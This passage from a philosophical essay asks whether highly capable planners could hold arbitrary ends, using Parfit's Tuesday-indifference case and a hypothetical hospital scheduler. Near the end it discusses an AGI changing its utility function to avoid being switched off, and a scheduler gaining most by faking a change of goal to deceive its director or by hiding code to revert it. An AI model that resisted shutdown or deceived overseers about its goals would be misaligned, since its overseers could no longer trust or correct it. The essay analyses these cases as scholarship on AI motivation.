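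Evidence about how minds usually develop cannot show that other kinds of mind are impossible, but it can matter a great deal when estimating risks. Dung notes that Railton's hypothesis is strictly compatible with the orthogonality thesis but goes against its spirit, because the hypothesis would make an amoral superintelligence unlikely. Häggström reports a suggestion from Stuart Armstrong, who defended the thesis in 2013, that we picture a machine's final goal moving through a space of possible goals as the machine revises it, and ask where it could settle. It could settle almost anywhere if the orthogonality thesis is true, but in only one place if the Moral Realism Tall Order is true. There may also be a moderate number of places, in which case designers would have to find out which are good and start the machine near one of them.

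If Railton is right, many of these places might include some sensitivity to other people's pain. That would make a machine with no concern for people less likely, but it might not rule out one with an odd gap in its concern. People learn to respond to both evidence and the needs of others, yet many still put off an ordeal when they know that waiting will make it worse.

### Kant, Hume and the authority of ends

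If planning itself depended on standards for ends, a highly capable planner could not have just any final ends. In *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers contrasts two views of superintelligence. On a Humean view, a system could have arbitrary values however intelligent and rational it was. On a view that Chalmers associates with Immanuel Kant, some values are more rational than others. If more intelligent systems are also more rational, and rationality limits what they can value, then intelligence limits what they can value too. Kantians can therefore hope that a superintelligence would be moral, but they should also expect it to resist if designers try to give it arbitrary values. Humeans will expect its values to depend on how people build it. Chalmers says he leans towards Hume but is not certain.

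A Kantian forecast depends first on the claim that rationality in the normatively thick sense rules out indifference to future Tuesdays. Even if that is true, we still need a reason to think that a machine with enormous skill at planning would be rational in that sense, and not just very good at planning.

Christine Korsgaard's *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason* (1997) may seem to support the view that high intelligence includes judging ends. Many subjectivists accept a requirement to take the means to one's ends but deny that there are any requirements on the ends themselves. Korsgaard argues that this combination is unstable. She imagines a man called Howard who needs a course of injections now to live past fifty, but refuses because he has a horror of injections. He seems to be failing to take the means to something he wants. But if a person's end is just whatever he wants most at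 the time, as revealed by his choices, then Howard's end was to avoid the needle, and he has achieved it.

On this account, nobody could fail to take the means to his end, because whatever he did would show what his end was. Korsgaard argues that a rule nobody can break does not require anything of anyone. To criticise Howard, we have to distinguish the end he has committed himself to from what he wants most when he sees the needle. That commitment must also have some authority over him, or he could drop it whenever it became unpleasant. She concludes that we can be required to take the means to our ends only if something gives those ends authority.

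The Tuesday man raises the same problem. Suppose he is about to book the Tuesday operation when he suddenly changes his mind and books Wednesday. We could say he made a planning error, given his aims. But we could also say that he briefly wanted to avoid the pain and planned correctly for that end. To call his choice an error, we have to think he ought to have stuck to his original end.

Korsgaard's argument seriously challenges the view that means-end rationality is the only kind of rationality, but it does not yet show that any particular end is irrational. If Howard's commitment to a long life can have authority because he has made it his own, the Tuesday man might give his peculiar end the same authority by committing himself to it. A Kantian needs a further argument to show that a rational person could not make that commitment.

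The argument also does not limit what a machine could do, because skill at planning does not depend on any requirement having authority. A chess program finds checkmates whether or not anything requires it to. Someone could accept everything Korsgaard says about Howard, deny that any ends have authority, and conclude that nobody is ever required to take the means to an end, but capable planners would still take the means to their ends.

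Korsgaard could reply that a machine like this doesn't really act. She thinks that following the requirement is part of willing an end, so something that is not subject to it has no will. David Enoch responds to arguments of this type in *Agency, Shmagency* (2006). He asks why, even if being an agent involves having certain aims, anyone should care about being an agent rather than a "shmagent", which is very similar but lacks those aims. If someone answers that we cannot opt out of being agents, Enoch replies that being unable to leave a game does not by itself give someone a reason to try to win it.

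Defenders of Korsgaard's approach can answer that only an agent can ask for a reason, so anyone who asks why he should be an agent already is one. This is a reasonable reply to a philosopher who asks the question. But the hospital scheduler does not ask it, and the reply gives us no reason to expect the scheduler to start behaving like an agent. If it doesn't meet Korsgaard's standard, it is a shmagent rather than an agent, but patient C will still be in agony on Tuesday.

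### Reasons for belief

Another argument from planning to ends starts from the need for a good planner to make accurate predictions, and therefore to respond to evidence. Dark clouds are a reason to believe that it will rain, whether or not one wants rain. So a capable planner already responds to one kind of normative reason. It might seem strange if it could see that C's medical history is a reason to expect the Tuesday operation to hurt, but could not see that the pain is a reason not to want the operation then. Parfit drew a similar comparison when he told Hume's followers that there are reasons for acting as well as reasons for believing.

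Standard decision theory represents an agent's beliefs as probabilities and its ends as utilities, which measure how much it values each outcome. For each action, the agent multiplies the probability of each possible outcome by its utility and adds the results, then chooses the action with the highest total. When new evidence arrives, the agent changes the probabilities and leaves the utilities alone. Müller and Cannon quote O. B. Vassend, who points out that nothing in the formal theory prevents an agent from changing the utilities and leaving the probabilities alone. If so, the theory doesn't explain why planners should revise their beliefs but never their ends.

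The explanation is probably that accurate prediction helps with nearly every end, while caring about Tuesdays does not. Suppose that, in the scheduling example with three patients, both schedulers wrongly predict that patient B's pain on Wednesday would be 9, when it would really be 1. Both will avoid operating on B on Wednesday. The ordinary scheduler will cause a total pain of 11 when it could have caused 10. The Tuesday-blind scheduler, which counts only pain on Monday and Wednesday, will cause a total of 6 on those days when it could have caused 3. Each would do better by its own standard if it corrected the prediction.

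Suppose that the Tuesday-blind scheduler has the right predictions and evaluates whether to start counting Tuesday's pain. If it made that change, it would choose the same schedule as the ordinary scheduler, with C on Monday, A on Tuesday and B on Wednesday. By its present standard, the total pain is 4 under that schedule and 3 under its current one. The change would therefore count as a small loss by that standard, even though it would spare C a great deal of pain.

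So people who build a planner have good reason to make it respond to evidence, whatever they want it to do, but no comparable general reason to make it care about suffering on future Tuesdays. An agent whose only aim was to keep believing something false would do better to ignore the evidence, but such exceptions are rare, and that agent would be of little use to anyone.

An objectivist can fairly reply that evidence is a reason for belief even when the belief is useless. A man who reads about the risks of an operation he had twenty years ago has reason to believe the statistics, though the belief can no longer help him. So evidence is not a reason because responding to it is useful, and there may equally be reasons to want things that are not useful to want. This may be a good defence of objectivism, but it does not help us predict how planners will behave. We should expect capable planners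 to respond to evidence because accurate beliefs are useful, even if that usefulness has nothing to do with why evidence is a reason.

Extending the comparison to ends requires showing that planners respond to evidence through a general ability to recognise reasons, which they could also apply to what they want. People may work this way. A doctor who weighs the evidence that an operation will be agonising usually also understands why that matters. A machine might work differently. A scheduler that learns to predict pain by adjusting its estimates until they match patients' reports can become extremely accurate without recognising anything as a reason. Changing the weight it gives to pain on Tuesdays from 0 to 1 would not improve any of those predictions, so this kind of learning would never lead it to make the change.

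## Would an arbitrary end make a planner fail?

The scheduler predicts pain well, but it could still be a bad planner if ignoring Tuesdays made its choices work against one another. The usual test is whether an agent's preferences fit expected utility theory, the standard decision theory. Whether an agent that ignores Tuesdays passes depends on the version of the case.

### The constant version

We can model the constant version by applying the hospital scheduler's cost formula to the agent's own pain over a week, with a weight of 0 for Tuesday and 1 for every other day. When outcomes are uncertain, the agent picks the option with the lowest expected weighted pain. Suppose a coin toss will bring either pain of 4 on Wednesday or pain of 1,000 on Tuesday. The expected weighted pain is ½ × 4 + ½ × 0 = 2, so the agent prefers the toss to a certain pain of 3 on Wednesday. If Tuesday also had a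 weight of 1, the figure for the toss would be 502.

In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), the philosopher Johan Gustafsson derives expected utility theory from four axioms. In plain words, they are:

- **Completeness:** given any two options, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- **Transitivity:** if it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
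- **Independence:** if it prefers X to Y, it still does when both options carry the same added chance of ending in Z instead.
- **Continuity:** if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it prefers a gamble between X and Z to Y when X is likely enough, and prefers Y to the gamble when Z is likely enough.

The constant agent satisfies all four axioms. It ranks options by a single number, their expected disutility, so its preferences are complete and transitive. To illustrate independence, suppose X, Y and Z have disutilities of 2, 3 and 10. If a coin toss might replace either X or Y with Z, the expected disutilities become 6 and 6.5, so the agent still prefers X. To illustrate continuity, suppose the disutilities are 0, 1 and 10. A gamble with a 5 per cent chance of Z and otherwise X has an expected disutility of 0.5, which is better than Y. Raising the chance of Z to 50 per cent makes it 5, which is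 worse than Y. The option with a disutility of 0 could be a Tuesday operation with pain of 1,000.

Many people with ordinary ends do worse on this test. Gustafsson describes someone who prefers a certain $1 million to an even chance of $3 million, but prefers a one-in-three chance of $3 million to a two-in-three chance of $1 million. The second choice differs from the first only by adding a one-in-three chance of getting nothing to both options, so this person violates independence.

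Gustafsson defends the axioms by arguing that people who violate them can end up paying for something they could have kept for free. He imagines a professor who prefers contract A to B, B to C, and C to A. A dean charges him $20 for each of three swaps, from A to C, from C to B, and from B back to A. The professor then has his original contract and $60 less.

A professor who knew all the offers in advance could avoid this by reasoning backwards. He would see that accepting the second swap leads to the third, and so to paying for A. He prefers C to that, so he would stop after the first swap. But Gustafsson and Rabinowicz argue in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* that some money pumps work even on people who plan ahead. In Gustafsson's version, the dean first offers to let the professor keep A permanently for a small fee. If he refuses, the dean will offer him B for A,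 and if he refuses that too, C for A. The professor knows that he would accept C at the end, so the offer of B is a choice between B and C, and he would take B. That makes the opening offer a choice between paying for A and getting B, so he pays, although he could have kept A for free by refusing every offer.

Nobody can exploit the constant agent this way, because its preferences contain no cycle or other violation. It will pay to move an operation to Tuesday, and it will never pay to move it back. By its own preferences, the money buys a better outcome, though we may think it is paying to be hurt.

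In *Prudence and the Reasons of Rational Persons*, MacIntosh (2001) gives another reason why planners need well-ordered preferences, which is that an agent without them may have no basis for choosing. The constant agent nearly always has one. It is indifferent between Tuesday pains of 10 and 1,000, so it would refuse an anaesthetic to save a penny, but that is still a choice. It can also learn from pain it doesn't mind, since chest pains on a Tuesday would let it infer that it may be ill on Wednesday and call a doctor.

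### The future-only version

Gustafsson's arguments assume that an agent's preferences stay the same throughout, but the preferences of Parfit's original man change. He satisfies all four axioms on any particular day, yet when Tuesday begins, the weight he gives to that day's pain changes from 0 to 1.

Suppose he has an operation booked for Wednesday, with pain of 1. The clinic could do it on Tuesday instead, with pain of 10. We can measure money so that paying 1 is as bad for him as a pain of 1. The booking clerk makes him an offer on Monday and another on Tuesday morning:

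| Day | Cost if he keeps his booking | Cost if he pays to change it | What he does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 1 | 0.5 + 0 = 0.5 | Pays 0.5 to move to Tuesday |
| Tuesday | 10 | 5 + 1 = 6 | Pays 5 to move back to Wednesday |

He now has his original booking and is 5.5 poorer. The clerk could have charged him nearly 1 on Monday and nearly 9 on Tuesday, for a total of almost 10.

Paying twice to end up where one started isn't always a mistake. A driver may pay for winter tyres every autumn and summer tyres every spring without ever changing her mind about which tyres she should have in January. But the Tuesday man changes his mind about the same two operations. On Monday he prefers the Tuesday one, but when Tuesday comes he prefers the Wednesday one.

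He loses money because of this reversal, and people with ordinary ends can lose money in the same way. A woman might pay on Monday to enter a race at dawn on Tuesday, and then pay much more at dawn to get out of it. Neither wanting to run nor wanting to sleep is senseless. So the sure loss does not show that ignoring Tuesdays is arbitrary.

Most people's preferences about pain also reverse over time. *Future-Bias and Practical Reason* (Dougherty 2015) discusses a case of Parfit's in which a patient wakes up in hospital with amnesia. He either had a four-hour operation yesterday or will have a one-hour operation tomorrow. Most people in his place would rather have already had the longer operation, though beforehand they would have chosen the shorter one.

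Dougherty argues that this bias towards the future is irrational because it changes how people trade experiences against other goods. His example is Victoria, who cares five times as much about future pleasures and pains as about past ones. She can spend an hour sunbathing, which is worth 10 to her, or mowing the lawn, which causes her discomfort worth −10 but gives her a tidy lawn worth 15. Beforehand, sunbathing scores 10 and mowing scores 5, so she sunbathes. Afterwards, the sunbathing is worth only 2 to her. The discomfort of mowing would also count for only 2, so mowing would now score 15 − 2 = 13. She therefore regrets her choice, even though she has learned nothing new.

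Dougherty argued earlier that someone with this bias who also dislikes risk will buy a series of insurance deals that leave her poorer and otherwise no better off. He admits that many people will be more confident that the bias is reasonable than that his premises are true. Anyone who takes that view cannot condemn the Tuesday man just because a clerk can take his money.

### Three remedies

A good planner would anticipate the clerk's second offer. If the man agrees on Monday to move his operation, he will pay on Tuesday to move it back. By his Monday weights, the total cost would be 0.5 + 5 + 1 = 6.5, compared with 1 if he leaves the booking alone. He therefore declines the first offer and loses nothing.

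Foresight protects him less well if he starts with the Tuesday booking. He knows that on Tuesday he would pay 5 to move to Wednesday, which would leave him 6 worse off by Monday's weights. So on Monday he would pay 2 to make the booking final. He would then have paid for a booking that he could have kept for free by not changing it, much like the professor who paid for contract A. But it is less clear that he is irrational. A smoker who pays a friend to lock up her cigarettes could also have abstained for free. MacIntosh thinks we should treat a future desire that we don't now share like a force of nature, and plan around it. Someone who wants a demanding career but expects to develop a strong desire for children may sensibly train for an easier career.

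The man can also bind himself when he starts with the Wednesday booking. If a booking that can't be changed costs an extra 0.2, he can pay 0.7 in all to have the operation on Tuesday. He needs this restriction because merely resolving to stick to his plan is unlikely to work. Gustafsson argues that it is irrational to follow a plan when, all things considered, one prefers to abandon it. On Tuesday the man is about to be in agony, and his reason for making the plan no longer matters to him.

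The remaining remedy is to change his own preferences. He could start to care about Tuesday's pain in advance, or he could stop caring about it when it comes. Either change would make his Monday and Tuesday preferences agree. On Monday he has to compare the options using the weights he has then. If changing his preferences is free, the results are:

| What he does on Monday | Money paid | Pain | Cost by Monday's weights | Cost counting every day |
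|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes each offer as it comes | 5.5 | 1 on Wednesday | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| Foresees the second offer and declines the first | 0 | 1 on Wednesday | 1 | 1 |
| Moves the operation and binds himself | 0.7 | 10 on Tuesday | 0.7 | 10.7 |
| Makes himself care about Tuesdays in advance | 0 | 1 on Wednesday | 1 | 1 |
| Moves the operation and makes his Tuesday self indifferent | 0.5 | 10 on Tuesday | 0.5 | 10.5 |

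He makes his Tuesday self indifferent, because that is the least bad option by Monday's weights. If we count every day, he would have been better off letting the clerk exploit him.

This doesn't depend on the particular numbers. If the man still has Monday's weights on Tuesday, he will do whatever is best by those weights. If on Tuesday he cares about that day's pain, he will sometimes spend money or accept pain on Wednesday to avoid it, which is a waste by Monday's weights. So he cannot lose by making himself keep Monday's weights, unless the change is expensive or has side effects. A change that costs 2 would not be worth making for one operation, since a final booking costs only 0.2. But he only has to make the change once, so it would pay for itself after ten operations.

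On Tuesday, he would refuse a change that took effect before that afternoon's operation. But he never cares about pain on later Tuesdays, even when it is Tuesday, so he would not object to a change that began at midnight.

There are also two ways to make his Tuesday self indifferent. One treatment might stop him minding the sensation, like Street's monk, so he would no longer suffer. Another might leave him suffering as much as before but keep this from affecting his choices. On Monday he doesn't care how Tuesday will feel, so he would buy whichever treatment is cheaper.

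Gustafsson objects that if people have to change their preferences to avoid exploitation, their original preferences still seem irrational. That may be a fair criticism of preferences that reverse at midnight. But the change turns the man into the constant version, who satisfies all the axioms and still books the painful operation. He may even count as prudent by the standard of Bricker's *Prudence* (1980), which describes a prudent person as someone who acts to get what he wants, has wanted or will want, and who tries where possible to want what he gets. Bricker judges prudence by the person's own idea of a good life, and leaves open whether prudence is rational.

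Not every planner would bother to become consistent. Bostrom points out that an agent with incoherent beliefs may lose very little if it never meets a clever bookmaker, and may save some effort by staying incoherent. The same seems true of incoherent preferences. Gustafsson can accept this, because he is asking whether the preferences are rational and says it doesn't matter how likely anyone is to meet an exploiter. But this means his arguments can't show whether an agent that violates the axioms would stay capable.

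A hospital scheduler that ignored patients' pain on a Tuesday until that day arrived would discard its schedule every Tuesday morning, and staff would soon notice and demand a repair. If engineers permanently set the weight on Tuesday pain to 0, the schedule would stop changing at the last minute, but patients would still be in agony on Tuesdays.

### Broome and the differences that matter

The constant agent passes the test because the theory lets it treat a pain on Tuesday and an identical pain on Wednesday as different outcomes. The philosopher John Broome has questioned how much the axioms can require if agents may distinguish outcomes however they like.

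In *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993), Broome distinguishes extreme from moderate Humeans. Extreme Humeans think that no preference is irrational, either on its own or in combination with others. Moderate Humeans agree about single preferences but think that some combinations are irrational, such as circular ones. Broome argues that the moderate position is unstable.

An example that Gustafsson discusses shows the problem most clearly. A man prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, visiting Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home. His preferences are not circular, although they look it, because he distinguishes two ways of staying at home. He explains that staying at home is cowardly when he could have gone mountaineering, but not when he could have gone to Rome. He ranks the cowardly way below mountaineering and the other above visiting Rome.

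This is a reasonable defence, but anyone with circular preferences can copy it. The professor could say that having contract A when he could have had B is different from having it when he could have had C. If we always accept such distinctions, nobody can violate transitivity. To prevent this, we have to say that some differences do not justify a preference, which implies that some preferences are irrational on their own. The moderate Humean denies this.

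Gustafsson accepts that the axioms need a restriction of this kind. He proposes treating two outcomes as the same if and only if rationality requires everyone to be indifferent between them. He also thinks it is irrational to care for its own sake about having been money-pumped, so people cannot escape his arguments by saying that they care about this. He acknowledges that limiting what people may rationally prefer departs from a purely formal theory.

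By Gustafsson's rule, the Tuesday man is consistent unless rationality requires him to be indifferent to the date of a pain. If it does, equal pains on Tuesday and Wednesday are the same outcome, so by preferring one to the other he prefers an outcome to itself. The axioms therefore can't show that he is irrational unless we first agree with Parfit that the date of a pain is no reason to prefer it. Broome's argument shows that some differences must be irrelevant, but someone could accept this and still think that dates matter.

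*Rational preferences and reindividuation of relevant alternatives in decision theory* (2017) defends moderate Humeans against Broome. It argues that decision theory starts from a description that already includes everything relevant to the agent, and does not assess whether that description is legitimate. Applying it therefore requires knowing what the agent cares about, but not what it ought to care about. If the professor cares only about rank and pay, his preferences are circular, and we can say so without judging those concerns.

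This defence works well if we know what an agent cares about before we see it choose. The hospital scheduler has a written formula that refers to pain and dates but not to earlier offers, so we can check whether its choices are consistent with it. With other agents, we may know only their behaviour. *a confusion about preference orderings*, a forum discussion, points out that an agent that repeatedly pays to move through the same states may still be rational on orthodox decision theory, because it may value the whole sequence. If we add a new concern to our description every time the agent seems inconsistent, we will never find it inconsistent.

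So Broome's argument brings back a thick requirement, at least for those who want to criticise an agent regardless of what it cares about. An engineer who only wants to know whether the scheduler will work against itself doesn't need one, because the formula already determines which differences count.

### Should ends be simple?

Some people think we can criticise the Tuesday man by comparing ends with theories. If two theories explain the evidence equally well, we should prefer the simpler one. A physicist who said gravity works differently on Tuesdays would need a very good reason for the exception. Perhaps we should be just as suspicious of an exception in what someone wants.

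But the physicist's exception is a problem because it is probably false and will lead to bad predictions, whereas the Tuesday man's end makes no predictions. If there are facts about what is worth wanting, as Parfit believed, a simpler account of them may be more likely to be true, and the man's exception would count against his end. This argument could persuade an objectivist, but a subjectivist does not think ends have to match such facts.

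Simplicity also doesn't reliably favour good ends. Caring about nothing is simpler than caring about pain on every day, so the man could simplify his ends by becoming completely indifferent, which would also make them fit together. Calculating digits of pi is a much simpler end than raising a child well. How simple an end is may also depend on the language we describe it in. In a language with a single word for "pain on any day except Tuesday", we could state the man's end as briefly as our own.

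Bostrom describes an instrumental reason for an agent to simplify its ends. The agent has to store and process its utility function, so it has reason to delete any part that uses many resources and is unlikely ever to affect a decision.

This gives the hospital scheduler no reason to start counting pain on Tuesdays. Storing a zero takes almost no memory, and the exception may affect the scheduler's choices every week. The scheduler would have a reason to delete the exception only if it hardly ever made a difference, for instance because the hospital had stopped operating on Tuesdays. The same reasoning could lead the scheduler to delete things we would want it to keep. If it had a complicated rule for sparing patients with a very rare disease from pain, it might save more memory by deleting that rule than by counting pain on Tuesdays.

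## Would grasping a reason move the agent or change its ends?

A planner can satisfy every axiom of decision theory and still be indifferent to agony on future Tuesdays, so consistency alone will not correct it. Someone who believes in objective reasons might hope that understanding why agony matters would change the planner's ends. A very intelligent machine would presumably learn this, and perhaps it could not do so and remain indifferent.

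Häggström (2018), in *Challenges to the Omohundro–Bostrom framework for AI motivations*, turned this hope into an objection to the orthogonality thesis, three years before he called a similar combination of claims the Moral Realism Tall Order. Dung reconstructs the objection roughly as follows:

1. There are objective moral truths.
2. It is possible to know these truths, so a superintelligence would know them.
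3. Necessarily, anyone who sincerely judges that she morally ought to do something has some motivation to do it.
4. So a superintelligence would have some motivation to act morally.

Häggström called this and his other criticisms "far from conclusive", though he thought they justified some caution about predictions that rely on the thesis.

Bostrom's answer to the second premise was that a superb planner might never acquire the relevant beliefs. Suppose that it does acquire them. Everything then depends on the third premise, which is a strong form of motivational internalism. Many internalists accept only something weaker:

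| Version | What it claims about someone who sincerely judges that she ought to do something |
|---|---|
| Strong | She necessarily has some motivation to do it. |
| Conditional | She necessarily has some motivation to do it if she meets a further condition, such as being psychologically normal or practically rational. |
| Defeasible | She has some motivation to do it, but something else may defeat it. |

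The conditional version allows that a severely depressed woman may know she ought to answer a friend's letter and yet feel no pull to do so. We can infer little from it about a machine, which may not be psychologically normal by human standards. We could require the machine to be practically rational, but if we mean this in the normatively thick sense, we have assumed what the argument was supposed to show.

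The defeasible version gives a little more hope. In the scheduling example with three patients, the Tuesday-blind scheduler assigns a penalty of 3 to its preferred schedule and 4 to the schedule that spares patient C. If it judged that it ought to spare C, and this gave it a motive worth more than 1 point, it would switch. So a weak moral motive can change what an agent does when the agent loses little by acting well. A paperclip maximiser that could use the whole planet as raw material would lose far more by leaving people alone, so a motive of the same strength would make no difference.

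Philosophers are divided about the main premises. Dung reports that in the 2020 PhilPapers survey, 65 per cent of specialists in metaethics, which studies the nature of moral claims, accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and 26 per cent towards anti-realism. On motivation, 41 per cent of these specialists favoured internalism and 45 per cent externalism, which denies the necessary connection. Among all 1,429 philosophers who answered the motivation question, 41 per cent favoured internalism and 39 per cent externalism, according to PhilPeople's *Survey Results*.

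These percentages are consistent with anywhere from about 7 to 41 per cent of specialists accepting both realism and internalism. If the two views were independent, the share would be about 27 per cent, but Dung thinks realists are more likely than other philosophers to be externalists, which would lower it. The question also did not separate strong internalism from the weaker kinds, so the argument's third premise probably has less than 41 per cent support.

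### The amoralist

The standard objection to internalism is the amoralist, who understands morality very well but does not care about it. She might write excellent papers on ethics and give her friends sound moral advice without being at all motivated by her own conclusions about what she ought to do. If such a person is possible, strong internalism seems false.

Strong internalists reply that she does not sincerely judge that she ought to do anything. On one account, she uses "ought" in inverted commas, roughly to report what other people call obligatory. On another, she is not really competent with moral terms. Dung points out that neither account denies that someone could talk and reason as she does. Internalists deny only that her conclusions are genuine moral judgements, on the grounds that the conclusions do not move her, however intelligent she is.

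A superintelligence could say that killing is wrong and then turn everyone into paperclips without hesitating. Strong internalism implies only that it was not making a sincere moral judgement, which Dung calls "not comforting". Similarly, defining a true friend as someone who helps when you are in trouble would not make anybody more helpful, though it might mean that fewer people count as your true friends.

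Dung's reply reveals a gap between the second and third premises. Great intelligence might guarantee that a machine can work out the right answer to every moral question, as an exceptionally gifted amoralist could. But the third premise is about sincere judgements, which internalists themselves think require more than right answers. Some internalists also claim that anyone who judges that she ought to do something has a reason to do it, but this claim is about reasons rather than motivation, so it would not help us predict what she does.

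An internalist could answer that the amoralist lacks a kind of understanding. Perhaps nobody fully grasps why cruelty is wrong without being moved by it, just as someone blind from birth may know all the physics of colour without knowing what red looks like. If so, Dung is too quick to say that the amoralist's failure has nothing to do with intelligence, because a more intelligent mind might grasp what she misses. But this is a prediction about how minds acquire moral concepts, like Railton's hypothesis about ethical learning, and it needs evidence that a definition of sincere judgement cannot provide.

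### The same argument applied to prudence

The argument might work better for the Tuesday man, because the pain is his own. We can replace the moral truths with the claim that he has a reason now to avoid agony on a future Tuesday, and the moral judgement with a judgement about what he has most reason to do. The first premise is then much easier to accept. It doesn't require belief in objective moral truths, and Sobel accepts it even though he is a subjectivist.

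The man also differs from an amoralist. No moral conclusion moves the amoralist, so an internalist can say that she never really means any of them. But the man takes trouble to avoid pain on the other six days of the week, and during a Tuesday operation he desperately wants the pain to stop. He plainly understands what it is for pain to be worth avoiding. Suppose he says on Monday that Tuesday's agony is worth avoiding too, and then chooses it anyway. It would be odd to say that he understands these words except when he applies them to Tuesdays. Either he does not believe what he is saying, or strong internalism is false.

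As Parfit describes him, he probably does not believe it, and internalism leaves open whether he would come to. Even if he did, he might not act on it. Many people sincerely believe they have most reason to see a dentist this month but never make the appointment.

Prudence is also irrelevant to a machine that feels nothing. The forum post that applied the Tuesday case to superintelligence suggests that a very capable machine would probably be conscious and would then come to value pleasure. Some highly intelligent people care nothing for others, the author says, but none are indifferent to their own suffering. But less intelligent people and dogs mind their suffering just as much, so this is no evidence that the concern comes from intelligence.

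The author says that a machine that cared only about its own pleasure might not be a disaster, because it might enjoy itself so much that the world would be better overall, though this would be little comfort to the people it replaced. To conclude that the machine would care about those people, the author relies on Parfit's argument that the distinction between oneself and others is arbitrary, and accepts that this argument is controversial.

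### Why an agent usually keeps its end

A machine might understand everything about its end, including why people think it senseless, and still have a reason to keep it. An agent is more likely to achieve its present end if it keeps that end, so it has a reason now to prevent any change. Bostrom calls this goal-content integrity. Dung gives the example of wanting his football team to win. If this goal changed, he might join the other side, and his team would be less likely to win.

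Like Häggström's paperclip maximiser, the agent judges any change by the end it has now. This applies only to final ends. A footballer who wants to win will abandon a tactic that isn't working, because the tactic was only a means to winning.

But many changes of mind are not choices. A woman who reads that her favourite restaurant has failed a hygiene inspection believes it without asking whether believing it would serve her ends. If an agent's ends responded to reasons in this way, seeing that an end was worthless would change the agent whether or not the change served its present end.

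Even so, its present end would give it a reason to avoid situations that might change that end. If the Tuesday man expects that reading *Reasons and Persons* would make him care about future Tuesdays, then by the standard he holds on Monday, he should not read it. A more intelligent agent would be better at anticipating and avoiding such influences, so intelligence could help preserve a senseless end. Dung similarly allows that a superintelligence could be able to reconsider its final goals but not want to.

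### When it pays to change an end

Bostrom describes four kinds of exception. First, a complicated end may take up too many resources to store, though this gives the Tuesday-blind scheduler no reason to change. Second, if other agents can see what an agent wants, it might adopt keeping its commitments as a final end to win their trust. Third, other agents may have preferences about its ends, which it could have reason to satisfy or frustrate. Finally, an agent may have an end about its own ends, such as becoming compassionate.

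He adds in a footnote that an agent may have to restate its end when its understanding of the world changes. For example, when France replaced the seven-day week with a ten-day one in 1793, a man who did not care about future Tuesdays would have had to decide whether to keep counting seven-day weeks.

Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) develop the exception about trust in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*. They imagine an artificial general intelligence (AGI) that cares only about paperclips. When it reaches human-level intelligence, it realises that its programmers will probably switch it off. It could promise to look after them, but they would see that it had no reason to keep the promise once it was safe. So it changes its utility function to give equal weight to paperclips and its programmers' desires, because it expects this to result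 in more paperclips. Later it includes the desires of the rest of humanity. As a result, it no longer wants to turn everyone into paperclips when it becomes powerful enough to do so.

Three conditions explain most such changes, according to Miller and colleagues. The agent must expect to do better by its old standard, it must care how others will treat it, and others must be able to observe its utility function at least partly. We can adapt their example to the hospital. Suppose the director will give the Tuesday-blind scheduler a second operating theatre only if she trusts it to start counting Tuesday's pain. By its present standard, the theatre is worth 10 points and counting Tuesday's pain would cost it 3:

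| What the scheduler does | What the director does | Gain by its original standard |
|---|---|---|
| Makes a promise but keeps its old end | Sees that it would break the promise, and refuses | 0 |
| Visibly changes its end | Agrees | 10 − 3 = 7 |
| Convincingly fakes the change | Agrees | 10 |

The scheduler does better by changing its end than by making an empty promise, but it does best by deceiving the director. Miller and colleagues expect other agents to realise this and demand evidence that is hard to fake. A machine could also really change its end but hide a program that would later change it back. After the change, the machine would have a reason to search for that program, just as the director would.

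An agent's end can also be reversed through a series of changes, each an improvement by the standard the agent had at the time. Miller and colleagues imagine a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser that form an alliance and agree to value both products equally. A more powerful machine that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips then threatens them with war unless they adopt its ends. They agree because, by their new standard, enough extra thumbtacks would make up for losing every paperclip. The original paperclip maximiser now hates paperclips. It could have prevented this by including in its first change a strong aversion to any later change that was worse by its original standard.

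Miller and colleagues accept a weak form of the orthogonality thesis, on which nearly every combination of intelligence and final goal is possible in some environment. They reject only a strong form, on which nearly every combination is possible in any environment. They think that where many equally matched machines compete for survival, all the survivors might end up with almost the same utility function, because any machine that gave less weight to winning allies and deterring rivals would die. But a machine that is by far the most powerful agent around, which is the kind people have most reason to fear, has no need to please anyone, and they say that the full thesis applies to it.

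In Parfit's terms, the scheduler has a state-given reason to care about Tuesday's pain, since caring about it would bring a second theatre. The pain itself plays no part in its decision. The scheduler could have had an equally good reason to ignore Wednesdays as well, if the director had wanted that. Parfit predicted that well-informed and unbiased people would come to hold similar normative beliefs because those beliefs are true, whereas the survivors in Miller and colleagues' competition would come to resemble one another because of what their allies and rivals rewarded.

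### How people change their ends

People seem much less protective of their ends. Bostrom, like Häggström, suggests that this is often because we do not know precisely what our ends are, so when we appear to change them, we may be changing only our beliefs about them.

Bostrom accepts that people sometimes change their ends too. A woman who decides to have a child may expect to love it for its own sake, although she does not particularly like children at the time. She may want to become someone who cares about another person in this way, or she may want the experiences and social role of a parent, which she cannot have without the change. Either way, her existing ends favour the change, so her case fits Bostrom's account.

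His explanations work less well for accidental parents. A man who never wanted children may find, a few months after his daughter is born, that he would give up almost anything for her. He didn't choose this change to serve an earlier end, and some of his earlier ends may have counted against it. So human ends can change in ways that earlier ends don't support.

It is harder to say whether he changed because he grasped a reason. He would probably say that he now sees how much she matters. A biologist might say that parents who became attached to their infants left more descendants, and that he would have become attached to her whether or not she mattered. Both could be right. People whose ends followed the reasons against instinct and self-interest would be better evidence, but we could identify them only if we first agreed on what the reasons were.

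Dung also suggests that intelligence and final goals could be independent in machines even if they are not in humans. So a machine's ends might never change in the way this father's did. If experience did change them, they might become kinder or stranger.

### Vague and uncertain ends

An agent can only defend its present end if that end is fairly definite. Suppose a hospital tells its scheduler to keep patients comfortable, and some patients take a drug that makes them forget their pain by the evening. The scheduler can ignore this pain if "comfortable" covers only what patients remember, but not if it covers every moment. The instruction fits both interpretations equally well, so the scheduler has no reason to resist adopting either. An insight into what is bad about pain could therefore lead it to choose one without having to overcome a definite end.

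An agent might also change its ends because they conflict. A scheduler that wants both to minimise pain and to let patients choose their dates would face a conflict if a patient insisted on Tuesday, when the operation would hurt most. Bostrom notes that some people want to modify their final ends to make them more consistent. But the scheduler could become more consistent by giving up either end, so wanting consistency is not enough to decide between them.

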